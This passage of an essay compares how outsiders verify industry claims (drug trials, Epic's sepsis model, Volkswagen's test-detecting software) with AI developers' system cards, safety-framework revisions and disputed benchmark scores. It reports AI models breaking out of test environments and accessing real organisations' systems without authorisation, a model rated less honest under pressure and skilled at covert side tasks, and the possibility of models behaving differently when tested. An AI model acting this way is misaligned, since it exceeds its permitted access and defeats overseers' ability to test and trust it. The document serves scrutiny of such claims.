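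Who counts as a participant also affects a study's results. At a 2019 conference, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treatment group if they didn't finish the programme but kept struggling pupils in the comparison group. Wolf found similar choices in some of the developers' studies, usually in the fine print.

Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but not "fraud across the board". She said developers believe in their products and want a study that makes them look as good as possible. Researchers who heard her present the results said they weren't surprised. School administrators had less chance to be suspicious, because studies didn't always disclose developer funding. Wolf often had to contact the researchers to find out whether a developer had paid.

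### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors can easily miss it at first. Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

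Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the team's alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and raised no alarm in 83% of those without it. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so the model would have caught 22 of those 66 and raised about 159 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight would have been correct.

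Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a fair point about the false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer of them. But a higher threshold would also have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which takes account of every possible threshold.

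A difference in how sepsis was defined explains more of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise, especially about when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could predict the billing codes accurately partly by repeating the doctor's suspicion, which would be of no use to the doctor.

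Patients also differ between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an average of 0.65. The 11 sets of results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. Epic had tested it at three sites, and may have correctly measured 0.76 there because the task was easier at those hospitals.

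Patel and colleagues also looked at Epic's other prediction tools. This is useful because the sepsis model became well known through its poor results, so it is unrepresentative of the company's claims.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC according to Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
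| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, but for three of the six tools the difference was 0.03 or less. Where the difference was larger, the comparison isn't always fair to Epic. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life tool included only cancer patients. In the third, which covered more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over, the score was 0.82, about halfway between Epic's figure and the average. The shortfall for sepsis is serious, though. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.65 means the model's advantage over guessing was only about half what Epic had reported.

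Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper can't have been the only reason. The new version switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals could adjust it to their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, and they found 0.82 to 0.92. This agreement is more convincing because Wong was also the first author of the critical 2021 paper.

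Epic's number held up, but all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the result doesn't apply to a hospital that uses it as delivered. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't ready, which excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. Most alarms were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, which could have surprised a hospital that looked only at the AUROC.

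Epic's accuracy figure was a claim about its product, and any hospital with the model and its own records could have tested it. Yet the Michigan paper came three years after the release, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### A car that recognised the test

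American regulators used to approve cars based largely on a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Manufacturers know the schedule in advance.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The team connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove through cities, along motorways and up hills. In laboratory tests on rollers, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW that the team tested in the same way mostly stayed near or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the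 roads for the Volkswagens' results.

The researchers had found a gap but not its cause, which could have been innocent. Hills and hard acceleration raise any car's emissions, so even an honest manufacturer's cars may do worse on the road than on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much.

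In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Anyone with one of the cars and an analyser could measure its emissions on the road, but Volkswagen disclosed how it had designed the software only after US federal and Californian regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models for sale without an explanation.

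### Omission, favourable tests and deceit

Most of the gap for antidepressants arose because companies or journals left out whole trials and some articles left out the main result. In education, omission probably combined with favourable tests, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Epic's gap for sepsis came mainly from the test setting: its definition of the illness, its choice of hospitals, and an input that already contained clues to the diagnosis. Only Volkswagen's gap, by far the largest, required deliberate deception.

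The other three gaps should not be ranked by size, because an overstatement of 32% in a drug's effect and a ratio of 1.7 in pupils' test scores measure different things, and a small error may harm doctors more than a large one harms schools. It is more useful to compare how outsiders detected each gap. Independent testers with access to the product could detect the gap at Epic and show that something was wrong at Volkswagen. They could not have measured the omissions in the antidepressant literature. A new trial of one of the drugs could show that journals had overstated its effect, but not that 22 disappointing trials were missing. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's list to show that.

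Registration works against omission because it gives everyone a list of trials to check against the published results. If a company must announce a trial and name its main outcome before it knows the result, readers can see when the result is never published or when an article features a different outcome. Wolf and colleagues recommend registration for education research too, and a society of education researchers opened a register in 2018.

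Registration does much less to stop a developer from choosing a favourable test. Epic could have registered its study in advance, including its use of billing codes to define sepsis, and still have reported 0.76 to 0.83. Readers would have known the definition, but only an independent test could show how much it mattered. Advance notice can even make cheating easier, as it did for Volkswagen, because software can recognise a test only if its designers know what the test looks like. A good register would therefore commit a developer to testing for a particular danger and publishing the result, while an outside body kept the questions or the driving route secret.

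### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI companies have the same opportunities as drug companies to leave out results, since they generally decide which tests to run and which to publish. But no regulator holds a complete list of the tests each AI company ran, with methods fixed in advance and raw data attached, as the FDA does for drug trials. Until someone has such a list, nobody can put a figure like Turner and colleagues' 32% on the effect of the AI industry's omissions. Outsiders who rerun a benchmark can find out whether the published score was too high, as they have in several disputes, but not how many other scores the company withheld.

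The drug-industry figures don't justify marking down every AI safety result by a third, partly because the direction of the bias is less predictable in AI. A drug company always wants the effect to look large, whereas an alarming result about an AI model can also serve as advertising for it.

Drugs also stay in use longer than AI models. The 2008 antidepressant study covered drugs that the FDA had approved about a decade earlier, on average, and doctors were still prescribing many of them, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. A comparison that takes ten years might still show how honest a company had been, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

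Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, and investigators could look for the people who had ordered it. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it, a possibility Brundage and colleagues raise when they warn that more capable models may underperform strategically. The company could then believe its test results and publish them in good faith, even though they were wrong. As with the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, the remedy would be to measure how the model behaves in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory.

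Registration would also need some changes, because much AI safety testing is exploratory. Testers notice something odd and follow it up, and they can't list those tests in advance. Education researchers have a milder form of this problem, because a study in a real school often needs adjusting once it has begun. An AI company could still register the tests it knows it will run and keep a dated log of the ones it adds, including those it abandons.

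## How much of an AI safety document can a reader check?

Outsiders don't have a full list of the tests an AI company ran, so to judge a model's safety they usually have to start from what the company published. A careful reader can still ask what evidence would settle each claim in the document and how much of that evidence the company has provided.

### From a short form to a 200-page book

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 and intended it to be short. Developers adopted the format, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 model cards showing that they fill in the template unevenly.

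Some of the largest companies' cards have since become very long. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz contrasted Google's "brief overview" of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's "150 page book", and a few months later, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's latest. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of what the longest cards contain.

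| Chapter | Pages | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, paid crowd workers, outside testers |
| Tests under the safety framework | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Criminal use of AI agents, attacks on the agents themselves |
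| Alignment assessment | 49 | Misleading users, evading safeguards, incidents during trial use |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's preferences and signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, medicine, languages |

Only three paragraphs of the introduction describe how Anthropic trained the model. The alignment chapter adds about seven pages on problems found in a review of the training data. Most of the rest consists of test results, which are product claims. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so those results also depend on a process claim, namely that the company ran the tests as described and reported what it found. The alignment chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this isn't an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

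The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, has found that their transparency improved at first and then declined, according to Zhu. Longer cards from one company therefore don't mean that the industry has become more open. The index measures only whether a developer discloses a given kind of information, so a company could score well with statements that turned out to be wrong.

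### One claim about the product and one about the process

The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 makes both a product claim and a process claim. The product claim is that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to obey. The process claim is that Anthropic's internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work.

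A reader would need the same six things to check either claim. The table marks which of them the two sentences provide.

| What a reader needs | Prompt injection | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Version or period | Yes: Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | No: neither the period nor the baseline |
| Prompts or method | No | No: only "internal measures" |
| Scoring rule | No | No |
| Threshold | Partly: no margin for "similarly" | Partly: a factor of two, but no length of time for "sustained" |
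| Raw results | No | No |
| Who decided | Yes: Anthropic | Yes: Anthropic, which adds that outside tests were consistent |

One sentence can't include all of these details, and the chapters of a system card exist partly to supply them. The card for Fable 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has about nine pages on prompt injection, with separate parts on coding, computer use and web browsing, and about two pages on the internal measures of pace. The two claims differ more importantly in what a reader can do when the document isn't enough.

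For prompt injection, a reader can run a new test. Anthropic still sells both models, so anyone can hide instructions in a hundred web pages, have both models read them, and count how often each one follows the instructions. The comparison won't be exact, because Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. A customer may therefore be attacking a better-protected system than the one in the card. A different set of attacks could also favour the older model without making Anthropic's statement false, since the statement covers only the tests the company chose to report.

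To check a benchmark comparison, a reader needs to know each model's settings as well as its version. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, examines the benchmark table on the Opus 5.5 launch page, where the score on one set of scientific tasks rises from 29.0% for Opus 5 to 58.7% for Opus 5.5. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into a problem. According to Maier, Anthropic states on the page that it tested at maximum effort, but not which setting produced the Opus 5 scores. Maier treats this as missing information, not as evidence of a trick. An outsider with access to both models could run Opus 5 at every setting and see which one gives 29%.

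Readers can't check the pace of development in a similar way. Even someone with the company's records would have to decide what normal progress looks like and separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff or computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. A reader who sees in two successive cards that a model stayed below the threshold therefore needs to check that both cards used the same one.

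The outside tests Anthropic mentions help only a little. METR, which was not paid for the work, gave Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest in speeding up the training of a small language model. It wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research dramatically, or would do so once staff had Opus 5.5. But it stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" accurately describes such findings, but they would also have been consistent with a range of other speeds.

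A later estimate suggests how much the missing definitions matter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November report put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. The best guess is so close to the threshold of 2 that the result may depend on what counts as "sustained" and which measure the company uses, though a November estimate doesn't refute a statement made in September. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that its next model had not crossed the threshold.

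Sometimes the company provides the results but not the rule for interpreting them. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had people attempt difficult biology projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Unless the company commits to a number beforehand, it can decide what the results mean after seeing them, much as drug companies could when they chose which outcome to feature.

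A company has good reasons not to publish everything in the table. Attackers could use a list of successful prompt injections, and developers could train their next models on it, which would spoil the test. The company could avoid both problems by giving the list to a trusted outsider, but readers of the card would then have to trust the outsider's account of the result.

### What two larger studies found

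Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It uses a six-part reproducibility rubric to grade whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to the test conditions.

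All three obstacles appear in what Anthropic published about Opus 5.5. The launch page says the main alignment test covered "thousands of simulated scenarios", while *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number as roughly 2,000. Both can be right, but someone who read only the launch page might imagine a much larger test. The launch page also reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to speed up a web app. This figure is precise, but nobody can repeat the test without the app and a definition of success. The internal measures of pace are an example of the third obstacle.

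Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true verifiable share could plausibly be between about 13% and 33%.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford University. Mahule graded the support for each claim on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About 38% of the claims were well supported, 20% were unsubstantiated, and the other 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated.

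One likely reason is that safety claims tend to be broader. "The model scored 70% on this benchmark" specifies the test, while "the model refuses harmful requests" could refer to thousands of different tests. But Mahule's percentages can't be applied directly to the Opus 5.5 card. Many people who post models on Hugging Face have far fewer resources than Anthropic, and the HELM reports aren't developers' own accounts. The two studies also used different scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% doesn't show which group of documents was better.

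Neither study found that the remaining claims were false. A claim that fails Chaudhury's test may still be true, and outsiders may be able to confirm it by other means, as customers can with Anthropic's claim about the running costs of Opus 5.5. Outsiders can seldom do this for claims about the development process.

Some of the least informative claims are also the least likely to be proven wrong. Anthropic could correct its error about the training data for Opus 4.5 only because the original statement was specific enough to be wrong. Counting only known errors would therefore make the vaguest developer look the most accurate. The share of verifiable claims is more useful, but it measures how well a developer documents its statements, and a dishonest developer with thorough documentation could still score highly.

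### Promises that change without notice

Chaudhury and Mahule both examined developers' claims, but safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, and developers revise the frameworks. When they issue a new version, they usually publish some account of what changed, such as a list of edits or a blog post. Zhu measured how much a reader could learn from those accounts.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments, old and new, through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. A commitment here is any statement that the company will follow a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". A change to a commitment is material if it affects at least one of six things:

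- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly it binds the company;
- what the company will disclose;
- what the company must do about the result.

Zhu classified a material change as "announced" if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was "partly announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" if the account didn't identify the change even in general terms.

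Let A, P and S be the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes, and let M be their total. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Zhu's rates cover eight of the twelve revisions, because xAI made the other four and published no account of them. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 118/392, or 30%.

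The strict rate minus the lenient rate is P/M, the share of changes that were partly announced, which is 34%. The two standards differ only on whether a partial announcement, such as a statement that some procedural commitments changed, is enough. A reader of such an announcement knows where to look but still has to compare two long documents to find out which promises the company has dropped.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
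|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |

Leaving out xAI makes the industry look better than it is. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would be 71% and 43%. But the rates fall to 49% (strict) and 20% (lenient) when Zhu groups the changes by section of the document instead of counting each commitment separately.

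Some of the individual changes are substantial. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from its 2020–2024 pace. The next version removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. Its new version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes omitted this. Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it also did not identify the change in its account.

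The developers weakened, removed or moved out of the framework about three-quarters of the existing commitments they materially changed. They were also less open about these changes than about strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of the weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The figure for new commitments was 62%. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, the exception being Anthropic's first.

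Haste or forgetfulness could explain why the accounts are incomplete, since their writers tend to record the changes they set out to make. Neither explains why the accounts omit weakenings more often. Embarrassment would explain that, but Zhu draws no conclusion about motives and suggests that the writers may be more enthusiastic about the new measures. Zhu had no figures for comparable documents in other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

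The coding is the least certain part of the study. A Claude model did the first pass using Zhu's written rules, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Language models also carried out the reliability checks: three fresh runs of the first pass, a blind re-coding of 249 disputed entries, and a review of 50 sampled entries by two other Claude models. No person other than Zhu coded the changes.

The two models' codes in the last check largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material. They matched much less on how well the developers had announced those changes, mainly because the models separated announced from partly announced changes differently. Agreement on that question was too low even for tentative conclusions by the usual standard. This affects only the strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, while the lenient rate does not. On the sample, the strict rate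 was 58% by Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% by the two models', so the exact figure is uncertain, but it was above half in all three cases.

Using Claude as a coder also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's own framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The strict rate is 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the other developers combined, which gives no sign of strong favouritism. Still, a few human coders with no stake in the result would make the study more convincing.

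A developer can fix most of the problem with little effort by publishing a redline, a copy of the new version with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five revisions, though not for its largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts omitted two of them. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which goes beyond what current rules in California and the European Union require.

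Readers also need the earlier versions of a document to check what has changed. Developers replaced nine of the files Zhu collected without giving them a new version number, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic publishes an itemised history of its compliance framework, which is a separate document on how it meets its legal duties. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so the public can no longer check whether the history is complete.

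### When companies volunteer bad news

AI companies also publish a good deal that makes them look worse, often when no outsider could have made them. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model it evaluated. The Mythos 5.1 card describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic adds that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and so may be harder to monitor.

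Some of the corrections are very small. In February 2026, Anthropic changed a benchmark score in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. A more interesting correction on the same list concerns an earlier promise. The original card said the promise applied to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but it covered only "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. The corrected card describes the promise accurately, and more narrowly than the original card did. Because Anthropic printed both wordings, readers could see exactly what had changed, which is what Zhu wants from revisions of safety frameworks.

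Such admissions are evidence that the company doesn't remove everything unflattering, and they give critics material to examine. Four days after the release of Opus 4.6, an outside reader argued in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated: A Critical Analysis* that the card exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's own safety framework. The reader also called Anthropic more transparent than any other leading AI company and said the criticism would have been impossible without that transparency. A company that publishes 20 vague pages avoids this scrutiny, so judging developers by the number of faults in their cards rewards the secretive ones.

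A list of admitted faults doesn't show what the company left out. A developer with ten embarrassing results could publish the three mildest and appear frank. Many admissions also concern behaviour that customers would soon notice, such as a model that goes along with malicious requests. An admission about process, such as the correction about the Opus 4.5 training data, is stronger evidence of honesty because the company could more easily have kept the matter quiet.

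A document that makes admissions can also have obvious gaps. Mowshowitz complained that both Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's much longer one for Opus 4.5 mentioned tests the company had learned a lot from but left out the results. That is frustrating, but better than not mentioning the tests, because readers know that results are missing.

The most serious recent admission first appeared outside a system card. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

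Anthropic deserves credit for looking, and for encouraging other companies to do the same, but its admission wasn't entirely unprompted. OpenAI's disclosure had given everyone a reason to ask whether other companies' models had done something similar, and any of the three organisations might have discovered the intrusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

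On July 24, between the two disclosures, Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5, which still rated alignment risk as very low. Anthropic presumably already had the transcripts that later helped change its mind. The rating may well have been sincere, but it depended on how thoroughly the company had read its own records, which readers of the card could not check.

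## What have outside tests of AI claims found?

Outsiders who doubt a company's account of its model can rerun a benchmark, gather results from everyone who has used the model, or check a proof line by line. Since late 2024, they have tested several prominent claims about AI in these ways, using only the product or public evidence, not the confidential documents that some reviewers see. They confirmed one claim in part and corrected the impression that other claims had given. In some disputes, they could examine the result but not how the company had obtained it.

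### How good a hacker was Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own software, so most doubters couldn't try it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected the announcement was overhyped. The sceptic complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that people's role in the discoveries was unclear.

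The fullest outside check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence the research group could find two months later. Epoch AI split Anthropic's claim into discovery and exploitation, both of which a successful attacker needs. Discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets an intruder corrupt a computer's memory. Exploitation means turning a known weakness into an attack, such as by finding the exact input that lets the intruder run any program.

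For exploitation, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted the models over time. Mythos Preview scored as high as the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for a model released about seven months later. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the existence of a jump is much more certain than its size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

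The review also explains why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some published tests used an early internal copy of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI mostly collected other people's scores, including some from Anthropic. Four sets of tests account for much of the jump. Anthropic built one of them and reported its own model's perfect score on it, while the British government's AI Security Institute built and ran another. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. These results give good reason to believe in the jump even without Anthropic's numbers, but the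 institute could get them only because Anthropic gave it a model that the public couldn't use.

The evidence on discovery is weaker because no benchmark of this skill was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This count can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws with almost any competent model.

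Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. One project can't settle the question, especially one where earlier tools had left so little to find. Companies in Anthropic's programme were more enthusiastic, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the model to elite security researchers. But these companies had received free credits, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

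Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them might be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. A direct test of the second point would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined code. It would not answer the sceptic's other question, which is how much people contributed to Anthropic's own discoveries.

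### Ten per cent or twenty-five?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on April 18, 2025 and found that the model solved about 10%, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports. (These scores are now of historical interest. OpenAI reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models.)

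The gap has several innocent explanations, most of which Epoch AI offered. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or let it compute for longer on each problem. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. The models also differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result.

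The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. If the later set included all 180 of the earlier ones, and every problem o3 solved was among them, its score on the earlier set would have been only 29/180, or 16%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the software around it or the computing time.

OpenAI's 25.2% may still be an accurate score for a version of o3 that customers never got, running for longer than most of them would have paid for. The 10% score was the better guide for someone deciding whether to use o3. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, concluded that readers need to scrutinise benchmark scores closely. Close reading would not have been enough, though, because the public could not repeat the test until OpenAI released the model in April.

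Epoch AI wasn't a complete outsider either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract had required OpenAI's permission before it could disclose the company's involvement, and acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, so readers had to trust that the company hadn't trained on them. If anything, the funding makes the retest more convincing, because Epoch AI published a figure that embarrassed its sponsor, but that doesn't settle what OpenAI did with the problems.

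### Two models called Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. *Llama 4*, by the programmer Willison, reproduces the launch announcement, which gave Maverick a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. Maverick's score put it in second place.

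But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that it didn't release. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked higher, and most of them had been available for some time.

Presentation may account for part of the difference. When LMArena's optional correction for the length and formatting of answers was switched on, even the experimental version fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

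Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models and that the one it entered on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had included "experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMArena changed its rules.

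Like the *Anthem* demo, the announcement was literally accurate, but readers naturally assumed that the product shown was the one they could get.

Some people also suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied. LMArena could test the downloadable model within days, but confirming the denial would have required Meta's training records.

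### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that people can solve all the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

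The two setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the games and manages its memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

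| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
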